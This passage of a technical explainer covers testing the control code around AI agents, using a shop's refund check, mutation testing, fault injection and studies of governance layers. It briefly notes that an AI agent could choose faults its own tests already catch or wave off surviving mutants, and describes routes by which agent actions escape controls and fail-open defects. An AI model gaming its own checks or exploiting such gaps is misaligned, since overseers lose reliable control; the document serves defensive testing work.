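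Control code probably resembles both cases. Two engines with different parsers and data structures are unlikely to have the same bug in reading an internet address, but two developers who read the same ambiguous sentence about a refund limit could easily make the same mistake. Comparison is therefore more reliable for finding implementation bugs than misunderstandings of the rules.

The main objection to writing a program several times used to be cost. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have started experimenting with generating many from one specification. However, programs written by the same model may well share more mistakes than programs written by students at two universities.

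The shop can reduce the risk by asking somebody who hasn't seen the refund code to write `should_pay` from the written rules. That person could still misread the limit, so a manager should also confirm the expected result for a refund of exactly $500.

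## Would the tests notice if a check were broken?

Cedar's developers found nine bugs that their tests had missed. A team can use mutation testing to look for gaps in its tests before a real bug gets through. The team deliberately adds a small fault to a copy of the working code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests on it. A test that fails has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the team has found a fault that its tests miss. The method goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

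### Breaking the refund check

Here is one way to write the shop's check, with numbered lines:

```
1  def decide(order, amount, approvals):
2      if amount <= 500:
3          return "pay"
4      if len(approvals) < 1:
5          return "hold"
6      for a in approvals:
7          if a.order == order and a.amount == amount:
8              return "pay"
9      return "hold"
```

Suppose the shop has only its three written tests: $400 without an approval, $740 without one, and $740 with the right one. A mutation tool changes the function according to a list of operators, which are rules for introducing a fault. Six simple operators produce 20 mutants:

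| Operator | Mutants | Killed | Survived | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a comparison (`<=` becomes `>`) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Move a boundary (`<=` becomes `<`) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete a condition, so that it always counts as true | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Make a condition always false | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip a returned value | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace a number with zero | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
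| Total | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

Two of the mutants are equivalent, meaning they behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. One makes the condition in line 4 always false. The other changes the 1 to 0, which has the same effect because a list can't have fewer than zero items. Both disable lines 4 and 5, which are only a shortcut. Without them, an empty list of approvals gives the loop nothing to examine, and line 9 returns "hold" anyway.

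The mutation score leaves out equivalent mutants:

score = killed / (total − equivalent) = 14 / (20 − 2) = 78%

The survivors are more useful than the score, because each one points to a missing test. One of them changes `<=` to `<` in line 2, so the shop holds a refund of exactly $500. Only a test at $500 can detect this. Another survivor deletes the second condition in line 7, so the check ignores the amount. An approval for $500.01 would then release a refund of $740. The only approval in the existing tests is for the right amount, so the shop needs a test with an approval for the wrong amount.

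Of the remaining two survivors, one drops the order number from line 7 and the other changes line 9 to return "pay". A test with an approval for the wrong order kills both, so three new tests bring the score to 100%. A coverage report would have led the team to only one of the four survivors, since the original tests ran every line except line 9.

Somebody has to decide which surviving mutants are equivalent, and no program can do this reliably for all code. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier studies found 10% to 23% of mutants to be equivalent. A developer can check 20 mutants of a refund check in a few minutes, but with thousands, most teams will have to accept an approximate score.

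### Do mutants resemble real faults?

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions. One is that programmers' faults are small. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, state it in terms of a program P, the function f that it should compute, and a finite set D of test inputs. A tester would like to choose D so that

if P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, then P computes f for every input.

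Mutation testing requires this only when a competent programmer who understood the task wrote P. If such a program is wrong, it is at least "close" to a correct one.

The other assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests which catch all simple faults will also catch more complex ones. *Hints on Test Data Selection* presents this as an empirical principle that nobody can hope to prove.

Some faults break the first assumption. A developer who never learned that large refunds need approval might write a one-line function that pays every refund. That function is very different from the correct one, and mutating its single line would not reveal the need for an approval test. The assumption also fails if the check is deliberately weak, which is possible when an untrusted model writes control code.

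Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested how often real faults behave like mutants. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs and found 1,179 possible bug fixes. In 357 of these, they could reproduce the fault and separate its repair from unrelated changes. They then compared pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposed the fault. If adding that test also killed more mutants, a developer trying to kill those mutants might have written the test earlier and caught the fault.

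This held for 73% of the faults. Another 10% needed a new or stronger operator, such as one that swaps two arguments. The other 17% had no suitable operator, for example because the repair changed the whole algorithm. Test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. Fault detection correlated more strongly with the number of mutants killed than with the share of statements that the tests ran.

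The 357 faults may not be typical of faults in permission checks. Developers had noticed each one and written a test for it, but a check that allows too much can go unnoticed for months.

The figure is also lower under a stricter definition that considers how many tests failed and why. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. Only 51% of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant, and about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. So a typical surviving mutant doesn't predict a particular bug, though it may still show the team a test worth writing.

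### Mutating the rules or the engine

A system that uses a policy language has at least two parts to mutate, the policy and the decision engine that applies it. A mutant of the shop's policy might contain the wrong refund limit. A mutant of the engine would apply the correct policy wrongly, for example by letting a rule that permits an action override one that forbids it. Tests written for the policy may miss faults in the engine, and vice versa.

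Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, mutated policies written in XACML. Their 11 mutation operators include reversing a rule so that it permits instead of denying, removing a condition, and changing how the policy combines rules that conflict. They applied these to 11 policies, including several from Fedora, a system for managing digital content, and produced 906 mutants. A set of requests killed a mutant if the mutant and the original policy gave different decisions on any request in the set.

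They compared three ways to choose the requests. These are averages over the 11 policies:

| Requests | Number | Share of rules exercised | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 89% | 47% |
| Smallest part of the random set found to keep its coverage | 3.6 | 89% | 38% |
| Built to make each rule affect a decision | 5.6 | 99% | 59% |

The best test set exercised nearly every rule but still missed about two fifths of the mutants. Six carefully built requests did better than 50 random ones, which matters if a person has to check each answer.

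Mutants that changed how rules or policies combine were the hardest to kill. The requests killed fewer than 11% of them, but at least 90% of several simpler kinds, such as reversed rules. Many of the combination mutants may have been equivalent, since the method of combining matters only when two rules that apply to the same request conflict. Martin and Xie counted equivalent mutants in the total, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. The shop's tests should therefore include requests that one rule permits and another forbids.

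Every request in this experiment went through the same engine, so the results don't show how well tests would detect a faulty one. To measure that, a team can mutate the engine's code and keep the policy fixed. Cedar's method of comparing two implementations suits this well, because a tester can put a fault in the Rust version and see whether any input makes it give a different result from the Lean model.

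The code that enforces the decision can also be broken. A mutant that makes a payment after receiving "deny" will survive every test that checks only the engine's decision. Developers can extend the method to the complete governance layer around an agent, but they then need tests that check what the layer does as well as what it decides.

### Mutation testing at Google

Mutation testing used to take too much computation for large programs, because the tests may have to run again for every mutant. Google runs 500 million tests a day to check 60,000 code changes, so it can't try every possible mutant. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company made the method practical.

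Google's tool mutates only lines that a developer has just changed and that some test already runs. It makes at most one mutant per line, using one of five operators, and skips code where a mutant is unlikely to be useful. During code review, it shows the author and reviewers the surviving mutants, at most seven per file. A reviewer can ask the author to fix one, and the author can mark one as not useful, which helps the tool choose better mutants later. Between 2014 and the time of the study, the tool produced 14,730,562 mutants for 662,584 code changes.

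Developers seem to respond to the mutants they are shown. The more often the tool had shown mutants in a file, the more test code developers changed when they next worked on it (rank correlation 0.9). In files with only coverage reports, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.24). Over time, fewer new mutants survived in the files with mutation testing, which suggests that the extra tests were good.

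Using the tool was optional for each project, so the developers who used it may already have cared more about testing. Petrović and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, such as larger code changes. They also examined high-priority bugs that developers had fixed. Their data suggest that the tool would have shown a surviving mutant when the bug entered the code, and that the tests added with the fix would have killed it.

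Two shortcuts in Google's tool would be unwise for control code. The tool ignores logging statements, which is sensible for most software, but the shop's rules require a log entry for every decision, so a mutant that fails to log refusals should count. The tool also makes only one mutant per line, which is too few for a line like line 7 of the refund check. That line has six mutants, two of which survive, so a tool that picked one at random would miss the gap two times out of three. Google found that tests usually catch either all the mutants on a line or none of them, so the loss is small on average, but a permission check is short enough for a team to try every mutant.

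### Scoring a fuzzer by the mutants it kills

Coverage doesn't show whether a fuzzer would notice a wrong result, so Görz and colleagues measured fuzzers by the mutants they killed. They made 141,278 mutants of seven open-source test programs and ran AFL, its successor AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz on them.

Running a fuzzer separately on every mutant would take far too long. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) proposes first running each fuzzer on the original program until it stops reaching new code. Replaying the saved inputs on the mutants then kills the easy ones with little computation, and the fuzzer needs to run again only on the rest. The paper also suggests combining several faults in one program when no input will reach more than one of them. With similar methods, Görz and colleagues needed about 16 years of processor time for the four fuzzers, which took just under a month on their machines.

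AFL++ did best, but killed only 8.8% of the mutants. It reached 30.9% of them and detected 28.3% of those it reached. Adding AddressSanitizer, which finds memory errors, raised the total only to 9.1%.

To find out why so many mutants survived, Görz and colleagues read 100 that had survived a further 24 hours of fuzzing. Eleven were equivalent to the original program, and five might have caused a crash. The other 84 changed the program's behaviour in a way that a fuzzer looking for crashes was unlikely to detect. They conclude that better oracles would now improve fuzzing more than extra coverage would.

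They also checked whether their mutants resembled real security bugs. Of 100 recent vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, a mutation could bring back 71, but this count is generous. Many of the repairs had added an error check, and the matching mutant reversed it, so the program rejected valid input as well as accepting bad input. An ordinary test would catch such a mutant much sooner than the original bug.

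The refund check shows how much the oracle matters. The grammar for refund requests produces 72 cases, which are enough to expose every non-equivalent mutant of `decide`. How many the shop actually detects depends on what it checks. Eight of the 18 mutants pay out money that the rules don't allow, so the table counts those separately:

| Test | All mutants killed (of 18) | Mutants that pay wrongly killed (of 8) |
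|---|---|---|
| 72 generated cases, looking only for crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Three written tests | 14 | 5 |
| 72 generated cases, with the property about payments over $500 | 8 | 8 |
| 72 generated cases, compared with `should_pay` | 18 | 18 |

The property catches 44% of the mutants and the three written tests catch 78%, but the property catches every mutant that wrongly pays a refund. The ten it misses all refuse valid refunds. A single score hides this difference because it weights every mutant equally. For a permission check, it makes sense to report separately the mutants that allow too much, and to treat any that survive as urgent.

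### When AI writes the code and the tests

An AI agent can write a check and a hundred tests for it in a few minutes, and all the tests may pass. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how good such tests are. It includes 90 tasks in which an agent has to write tests for part of an existing open-source program. The graders run the tests once on the working code and once after replacing the body of the relevant function with a stub, which might just return "true". Good tests should pass on the working code and fail on the stub.

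An emptied function is about the easiest mutant to catch, but some tests still passed on it. In one task, the function applied a user's rules to incoming email, and the emptied version always returned 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a test using two messages that the program had already seen. Its test checked that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left both messages in place. A function that does nothing passes all three checks. The reference solution tested cases in which something should change, such as a rule that deletes two of the three messages in a mailbox.

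Raghavendra and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. The agents wrote many tests, but with weak assertions. The tests tended to check what a function should do, and seldom what it should not do or what should stay the same. The best system, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 44% of the test-writing tasks, which also required the tests to cover everything the experts had listed. Models released since then may well do better.

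This weakness is a particular problem for permission checks. If somebody replaced the body of `decide` with a line that always returns "pay", only a test that checks for a refusal would fail. An agent that mostly tests successful refunds could write dozens of passing tests without ever checking for a refusal.

Barnes (2026) argues in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that mutation testing is especially important when the same agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges whether the tests are good enough. The result comes from running the tests, so it doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. Agents can also speed up the process by suggesting where to put the faults. Barnes cites an analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which language models produced mutants that resembled real bugs more closely than those from traditional tools.

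The agent that wrote the tests should not make the final decisions about the mutants, because it could choose faults that its tests already catch or dismiss a surviving mutant as equivalent to the original code. A conventional mutation tool with fixed operators avoids the first problem. A person can address the second by reviewing the survivors if the permission check is short.

A high score also doesn't mean that the code is right. If an agent misreads the limit as `amount < 500` and writes both the code and a test that way, the test kills the mutant that changes `<` to `<=`. This raises the score, even though the mutant is the correct version.

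### Mutating an agent's prompt

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's instructions. One AI agent turns a specification into tests, and another revises a prompt until the tests pass. A third agent then writes faulty versions of the prompt, such as one that lets a customer skip an identity check. This agent never sees the tests, so it can't choose faults to suit them.

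Changing a sentence in a prompt may not affect the model, so each mutant first has to produce the intended bad behaviour in a separate trial. About 87% did, and the system discards the rest after five attempts, much as ordinary mutation testing leaves out equivalent mutants. The tests caught 86% to 100% of the remaining mutants.

It is harder to tell whether tests have killed a prompt mutant than a mutant of `decide`, because a model can behave differently on each run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) mutates an agent's prompts, tools, model and context window (the text the model can take into account). It applies statistical tests to repeated runs, and the result can be pass, fail or "inconclusive". With a fixed sample size, detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, though stopping early when the evidence is clear can reduce that.

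These scores describe tests of the model's behaviour, not tests of the control code. If the shop edited its assistant's prompt to remove the instruction to seek approval, the assistant might start proposing unapproved $740 refunds, but `decide` should still hold every one. A test that checked only whether money moved would pass on that prompt mutant because `decide` had held the refunds. To kill the mutant, the test would have to examine the tool calls the model proposed.

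## What has testing of complete agent governance layers found?

The techniques described so far mostly test one part at a time, such as a policy engine or a refund check. A governance layer is a product that combines all the control code, from interception to logging. *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, published in November 2026, tests a layer called Oathpost with differential testing, fault injection and mutation testing. Animesh Shaw wrote the paper and also built Oathpost.

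That study's search for earlier work found none that compared all the interception points of a single system. *GatewayBench* (2026), for example, compares gateways only with other gateways.

### One policy in four places

Oathpost can intercept an action in four places:

- inside the agent's own program, through a wrapper around each tool
- at a gateway in front of a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools
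- at a proxy on the agent's network connection
- in a coding agent's hook, like those in Claude Code

The code in each place is a front end, which turns the action into a query for the decision point and applies the decision. The operator writes the policy once and expects it to apply the same way in every front end. If the online shop used Oathpost, an unapproved refund of $740 should wait for a person whether the request came through the wrapper or the gateway.

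This can go wrong in translation, for example if the gateway loses the amount. A front end can also misapply a correct decision by forwarding a refund that the decision point denied. If the decision itself is wrong, all four front ends will give the same wrong result.

The decision point runs two engines and makes no decision if their results differ. One is written in Python, and the other is based on Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. The decision point can also require a change to the action's arguments, such as removing an access key before the call goes out.

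### What the tests compare

The tests send the same cases through every front end. Oathpost comes with 180 cases that can run this way. A program generated 1,360 more by combining the policy's rules with values that programs tend to read differently, such as unusual characters and alternative spellings of network addresses. The generated cases have no expected answer, so the tests check only that the front ends agree with one another and that the two engines agree.

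A recorder between each front end and the decision point saves every question and answer, and a stub in place of the real tool records whether the tool ran. The tests can then compare:

- the decision, and the result of every rule, with those from the wrapper's route
- the request that the front end sent with what the caller supplied
- the action taken with the decision
- the audit log with the recorded question and answer

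They also run each role in two versions, one that enforces decisions and one that only records them. Both versions should reach the same decision. Instead of running the wrapper, the tests send the request it would build, so the results cover three real front ends and a baseline.

### Agreement and one defect

The author ran the full set three times, with identical results:

| Front end | Cases compared with the baseline | Same result | Cases it could not carry | No decision |
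|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 345 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 1,173 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 347 | 1,188 | 5 |

In each run, the two engines agreed in all 1,865 comparisons, and each decision had exactly one matching entry in the log.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because every front end sends its requests to the same decision point. Changing only the label that identifies the front end never changed the decision. The comparisons therefore mainly test whether the front ends translate actions correctly and apply the decisions.

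All five cases without a decision occurred because a preliminary check in the hook's front end stopped calls before they reached the decision point. In a fail-closed session, the front end refused the call but gave the wrong reason and left no decision in the log. The problem was more serious in a fail-open session, the default, where the front end gave the coding agent no verdict and only increased a counter of missing records. The coding agent's own permission rules then determined whether the call ran. The author tested the front end without a real coding agent, so it is unclear how often such a call would run.

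An operator could easily run a fail-open system without realising it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), a companion study of Oathpost, explains that the documentation recommends failing closed for every role that enforces its policy. But the default is to fail open, so an operator who switches on enforcement and changes nothing else gets the riskier behaviour.

To fix both problems, the preliminary check should pass any input it can't judge to the decision point, and role enforcement should fail closed by default. Other developers could start by looking for similar checks in their own front ends, since each check contains assumptions about what the decision point accepts.

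None of the 180 original cases could have exposed this defect. Oathpost's developer had tried suitable inputs before but compared only the wrapper's route with the proxy.

### Cases that the front ends could not carry

The 1,865 comparisons are 40% of the 4,620 possible with three front ends and 1,540 cases. In most of the others, the front end couldn't present the case without changing its meaning. An ordinary web request, for example, has no standard place to state whom an agent is acting for. The tests list each of these cases with a reason and never count them as agreement.

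The hook couldn't carry 77% of the cases, mostly because of limits in the test code. The adapter, which feeds test cases to a front end, presented every tool to the hook as an MCP tool. It never used the coding agent's own file and web tools, which let the front end work out an action's destination. Adapter limits of this kind explain 857 of the hook's 1,188 missing cases and 878 of the gateway's 1,195. These figures come from the author's reading of the source code, so tests with a better adapter might give somewhat different ones.

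All 367 of the proxy's missing cases come from limits of the proxy itself, and some of those limits are deliberate. For instance, the proxy determines network addresses itself instead of relying on what the caller reports.

The gaps are concentrated in certain rules. Of 859 cases about an action's destination, the proxy handled 831, while the gateway and the hook handled three each. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about whether destination rules work at the gateway or the hook.

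This also matters in live use, where an operator might write a rule about destinations and then deploy only a gateway that isn't set up to report them. Oathpost would treat the rule as not applicable, so the rule would never block anything. The log would record this, but nobody would notice without reading it. The author suggests a check at deployment that lists the front ends that can trigger each rule.

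### Would the tests notice a fault?

To check whether the agreement was meaningful, the author injected ten kinds of fault into each of the three front ends. The tests detected the fault in all 2,660 combinations of case and fault where it could affect the result. A control run without a fault raised no alarms.

The perfect score is less impressive because the faults came from the test suite's own list. Also, 1,836 of the 2,660 combinations changed part of an answer that the tests compare directly, so the tests could hardly miss them.

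The other 824 are more informative, because those faults damaged the request or made the front end ignore the answer. In 217 of them, the front end dropped the action's arguments. The decision stayed the same in 97 of those, and only comparing the recorded request with the original exposed the loss. A front end that lost a refund's currency would be similarly hard to notice. It would do no harm until the shop added a rule about currencies, and then the rule would not work.

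The author also made 149 mutants of the front ends' source code and ran the original cases on them:

| Outcome | Mutants |
|---|---|
| The front end produced no decision, usually because the decision point rejected its request | 55 |
| A decision, a rule's result or the action taken changed | 13 |
| Only the comparison of requests, actions and logs revealed the fault | 8 |
| Survived | 73 |

Most of the 55 mutants in the first row lacked a required field, which makes them easy to catch. Without that row, 73 of 94 mutants survived. Some of the survivors are equivalent to the original code, and others changed code that the adapters never run. But two exposed real gaps, both in fields that record whose authority an agent acts on. The generated cases can detect the loss of one of these fields, but no test reaches the other.

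Of 350 mutants of the engines and the code they share, 343 loaded:

| Mutated code | Mutants that loaded | Engines disagreed on at least one case | Survived every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python engine | 63 | 56 | 3 |
| Rules for Open Policy Agent | 173 | 121 | 45 |
| Code that both engines use | 107 | 51 | 38 |
| Total | 343 | 228 (66%) | 86 (25%) |

When the engines disagree, the live decision point makes no decision, so most of these faults would block requests instead of letting them through. Some faults were only narrowly detected, with 17 of the 228 mutants causing a disagreement on just one of 1,539 cases.

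The code that both engines use had the highest proportion of surviving mutants, at 36%, and a fault there can make both engines fail in the same way (a common-mode fault). Five mutants of this code were caught only because a person had written down the correct result. Many of the surviving mutants in the Open Policy Agent rules are probably harmless, for example because they remove a test that the next line repeats.

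Seven other mutants changed only the corrections that the decision point orders for an action's arguments. Oathpost's live check doesn't compare these corrections between engines, so it would miss a fault that left an access key in a request. The test suite does compare them, and the author plans to add this comparison to the live check.

Adding 1,360 generated cases raised the number of engine mutants caught only from 243 to 249, but those cases found the only real defect in the study. The defect was in a front end, and a score based on engine mutants doesn't measure how well tests cover front ends. A full run took about 12 minutes on a laptop, and the two sets of mutants took about eight hours of processing in total.

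A high mutation score can mean little if the mutants are easy to catch. In a smaller study, *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran 43 existing tests on five mutants of their own governance software and caught all five. Each mutant disabled an entire safety mechanism, such as the authority check, so the tests had only large faults to find. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they chose the mutants selectively.

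They found a real problem by a different method, trying all 160 possible forms of the record that shows a tool's new supplier has passed the operator's tests. The software accepted the record even when it contained no tests. The rule that every test must have passed is true of an empty list, so it should also require at least one test.

### How far the Oathpost results apply

One person built Oathpost, wrote its tests, chose the faults and judged the ones the tests missed, so the results show how well the tests catch faults that their author thought of. The cases are also synthetic, and the policy was made for testing. The percentages should not be applied to other products.

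Oathpost's source code is not yet public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments, but the author released the raw results and a script for checking the arithmetic. He also reported a serious defect in his own product, which is some reason to trust his other findings.

### Does the control see the action?

The Oathpost tests assume that every action reaches one of the front ends. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) examines that assumption. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, from none to one in the core of the operating system. By its analysis, five of the routes escape every control placed above that core, even if an operator combines several.

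They then tested the arrangements by replaying 15 fixed actions through a real agent harness, without a model. A separate sensor in the operating system recorded what happened, so they didn't have to rely on the control's own log. They classed each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a blocked network connection.

Before each run, their software sends an action that the policy must deny. The run starts only if the control refuses that action and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up could look like one with a gap in its coverage.

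One arrangement, which combined checks inside the harness with a gateway, checked seven of the 15 actions, and the other eight took effect unchecked. A control in the core of the operating system also checked seven, although its position could in principle let it monitor at least 13 of the 15 routes. Together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the actions.

Combining controls adds some delay, but probably not much. In the Oathpost tests, the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds through the wrapper, 43.9 through the hook, 54.7 through the proxy and 91.8 through the gateway.

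Unchecked routes add to u, the share of harmful actions on which the control code fails to apply the check. But eight out of 15 is not an estimate of u, because the 15 actions aren't a sample of what agents do. The actions also use only four of the 15 routes, so the findings about the other 11 come from analysis alone. And "checked" means only that an action reached the control, which could still make the wrong decision.

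### Designing for several interfaces

Operators can also try to rule out such gaps by design. An agent that uses a computer can often do the same thing through a window, a command line, a programming interface, a script or an MCP server. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, describe a protocol for applying one policy to all five:

1. The operator lists every route to each kind of action, and software confirms that all of them pass through the control.
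2. The control translates each request into a common description and checks it against the policy.
3. If the policy allows the action, the control issues a ticket that works once and only on that route.
4. Just before the action takes effect, the control checks that the request, the permission and the state of the system still match the ticket.

Suppose a manager approves a $740 refund on the shop's website. The assistant couldn't use that approval ticket on the command line, where missing details might have different default values, so it would have to request a new one. If somebody changed the order after the approval, the last step would stop the refund.

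Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two versions of the software, and all 3,464 runs ended as they should. They also compared the full protocol with simpler ones. One that used a shared policy without tickets or later checks gave the right result in 1,440 scenarios, or 83%. The other 292 involved switching interfaces, a change after approval, or permitted steps that together produced a forbidden result. This supports checking again just before an action, though the 83% depends on the mix of scenarios they chose.

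Their checks also rejected every mutant: 24 faulty route lists, 720 faulty translations and 26 faulty records of what happened. The 720 translations include only 12 kinds of change, each repeated on 60 routes. The code and data are private. The protocol's guarantees cover only the routes on the operator's list, and work by Toyoda and colleagues suggests that a complete list may be hard to draw up.

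### What happens to the results of a tool

Control code must also read what tools return, such as an answer from an approval service. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, followed 18 designed tool results through four Python frameworks from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and LangChain. In 13 comparisons, at least one framework kept information that a program might need while another lost or changed it.

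Google's framework passed every main test. OpenAI's kept the error marker where the application could read it, but generally left it out of what it passed to the model. In the shop, a failed refund might then reach the assistant looking like an ordinary reply.

Whether such a difference matters depends on the program that reads the result. When Patodiya treated empty optional fields as missing, 18 of OpenAI's 21 failures on images, links and similar content disappeared.

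Patodiya also tried a more flexible reader, which looked for data in the text of a result when the proper field was missing. It read 74 of 96 results correctly, compared with 49 for a strict reader. But it returned five wrong values, and nine values where the original had none. One result was designed to have contradictory decisions in its two parts, so the decision a program got depended on which part it read. Control code should therefore read a decision from one agreed field, and refuse the action if that field is missing.

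Patodiya tested the study's own oracle with 12 deliberate errors, and it missed one because it didn't compare the full text of some items. After a repair, the oracle caught all 12 errors in a new set and found 13 differences between the frameworks, up from 11.

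## How are errors, delays and the order of events tested?

Most of the tests described so far send one request, wait for the answer and check it. A refund system can pass all of them and still pay twice when a reply goes missing, or pay after an approval has expired. To find such faults, a test must control which components fail, how long each reply takes and in what order events arrive.

The shop's code has a fault of this kind. The function `decide`, from the mutation testing example, checks for an approval with the right order and amount but never marks that approval as used. If the assistant proposes the same $740 refund twice, `decide` returns "pay" both times. The 72 generated cases miss this because each contains a single request. Comparing `decide` with `should_pay` doesn't reveal the fault either, because both functions have it.

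Failures in live systems often occur only after several events. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five systems that store and process data across many computers. Of these, 77% required more than one event, such as a write followed by a restart, and the order mattered in 88% of those. But 90% of all the failures required no more than three events, so short sequences are worth testing.

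### Breaking one part at a time

The Oathpost study injected faults into the control code. Fault injection can also disrupt the services and people that code depends on, without changing the code.

The test should start with a refund that the shop would normally pay, such as one for $740 with a matching approval. If the approval were missing, the code would refuse the refund even without the fault, so a refusal wouldn't show how the code handles the fault. Suppose the shop also has a monitor that scores refunds for fraud from 0 to 1, and that approval requests expire after an hour.

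| Injected fault | Correct result | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The decision service times out | No money moves, and the log records that no decision arrived | The error handler continues to the payment |
| The monitor returns an unreadable score | The same as for a timeout, with the unreadable reply saved | The code turns the reply into 0, meaning no sign of fraud |
| The code can't write the decision to the log | No money moves, and staff get an alert by another route | The code pays and drops the log entry |
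| The person approves after the request has expired | No money moves, and the assistant has to make a new request | The late approval releases the refund |

If the code resends a request after a timeout, the reply to the first request may arrive while the code is handling another refund. Each reply needs an identifier so that the code can't apply a decision about order 1182 to order 1183.

*Fail-Closed* (Bob, 2026) describes a fail-open defect in gptme, an AI agent that can ask the user's code editor for permission before it runs a tool. In three places, an error handler treated a failed request for permission as approval. An existing test covered this case, but it passed because it expected the action to go ahead. The fix was to deny the action on any error.

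The log can also fail after the payment, when it is too late to refuse. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this as one of ten kinds of fault in software that carries out an agent's actions on a small test database. The most careful version didn't mark an action as complete without a saved record. When Xu blocked it from saving the record, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. For the shop, an unresolved payment is safe as long as the code doesn't pay again and somebody checks with the payment service.

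Xu also tried actions with invalid or outdated authorisation. The fail-open version carried out all 100 actions, and every fail-closed version blocked all 100. The simplest fail-closed version was about as fast as the fail-open one, so failing closed caused no measurable slowdown.

### What simple tests of error handling would catch

Yuan and colleagues studied 198 failures, of which 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or its data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

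| Mistake in the error handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| Shut down the whole system after catching too broad a range of errors | 8% |
| Was unfinished, with a comment such as "TODO" | 2% |
| Was wrong in a way that any test reaching the faulty lines would expose | 23% |
| Contained a more complex mistake | 34% |

Simple tests or code reviews could have caught all but the complex mistakes, and the ones they could have caught led to 58% of the catastrophic failures. One unfinished handler brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

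Injecting faults at random often fails to reach these handlers, because the system must first be in an unusual state. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each handler and working out a test that reaches it. The shop's refund code might have only a dozen handlers, so the team could make a stub produce each error in turn.

Yuan and colleagues also wrote Aspirator, a program that searches Java code for the three simplest mistakes in the table. It reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, along with 115 false alarms. Its rules would not have caught a defect like gptme's, where the handlers contained finished code that returned the wrong answer.

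The 92% figure may not apply to approval checks. In a storage system, bad error handling can cause an outage that everybody notices, whereas a wrongly released refund may go unreported. But developers of approval checks probably also neglect to test their error handlers because errors are rare in normal use.

### Replacing the monitor with a stub or a recording

Replacing the monitor with a stub, like replacing the model, makes it practical to run millions of tests. The stub can also follow a script, for example returning 0.2, then 0.9, then text that isn't a number, then nothing.

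Recorded answers are more realistic. The shop could save the real monitor's replies to a few hundred refunds and replay them as often as it likes. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems using 96 recorded model responses, without calling a model.

Replaying recorded answers in their original order gives wrong results if the code makes its calls in a different order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* instead matches each call to a recording by its arguments and the state of the session. The score saved for a $740 refund on order 1182 is then returned only for a request for that refund. If no recording matches, the test should stop and report the missing recording, because an invented score could hide a fault.

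*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool's replies during a normal run, then repeats the run and injects one of 12 types of fault. Once the agent departs from the recording, its later calls go to the real tools. The shop would therefore need a stand-in payment service first, or a test could pay out real money.

The shop should test every type of fault equally often, because in control code a rare fault can do as much damage as a common one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead tests agents with faults in roughly the proportions expected in live use, including 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 3% malformed replies and 2% empty replies. That mix is suitable for measuring how well an agent copes with ordinary conditions, but there is a 13% chance that 100 faults drawn from it include no empty replies.

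Stubs and recordings leave the monitor's judgement untested, and they miss replies that nobody has recorded or thought of. If a new version of the monitor returns its score under a different name, every replayed test will still pass. A developer who misunderstands the monitor's format may also build the same mistake into the stub. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore recommends confirming improvements with a limited release to live users. The shop could also run a few hundred tests with the real monitor before each release.

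### Model outputs that have caused failures

Past bug reports can suggest what a stub should return. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) examines 255 issues in which an agent failed because of how its harness handled a particular model response. The issues came from 3,037 bug reports for two coding agents, Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI.

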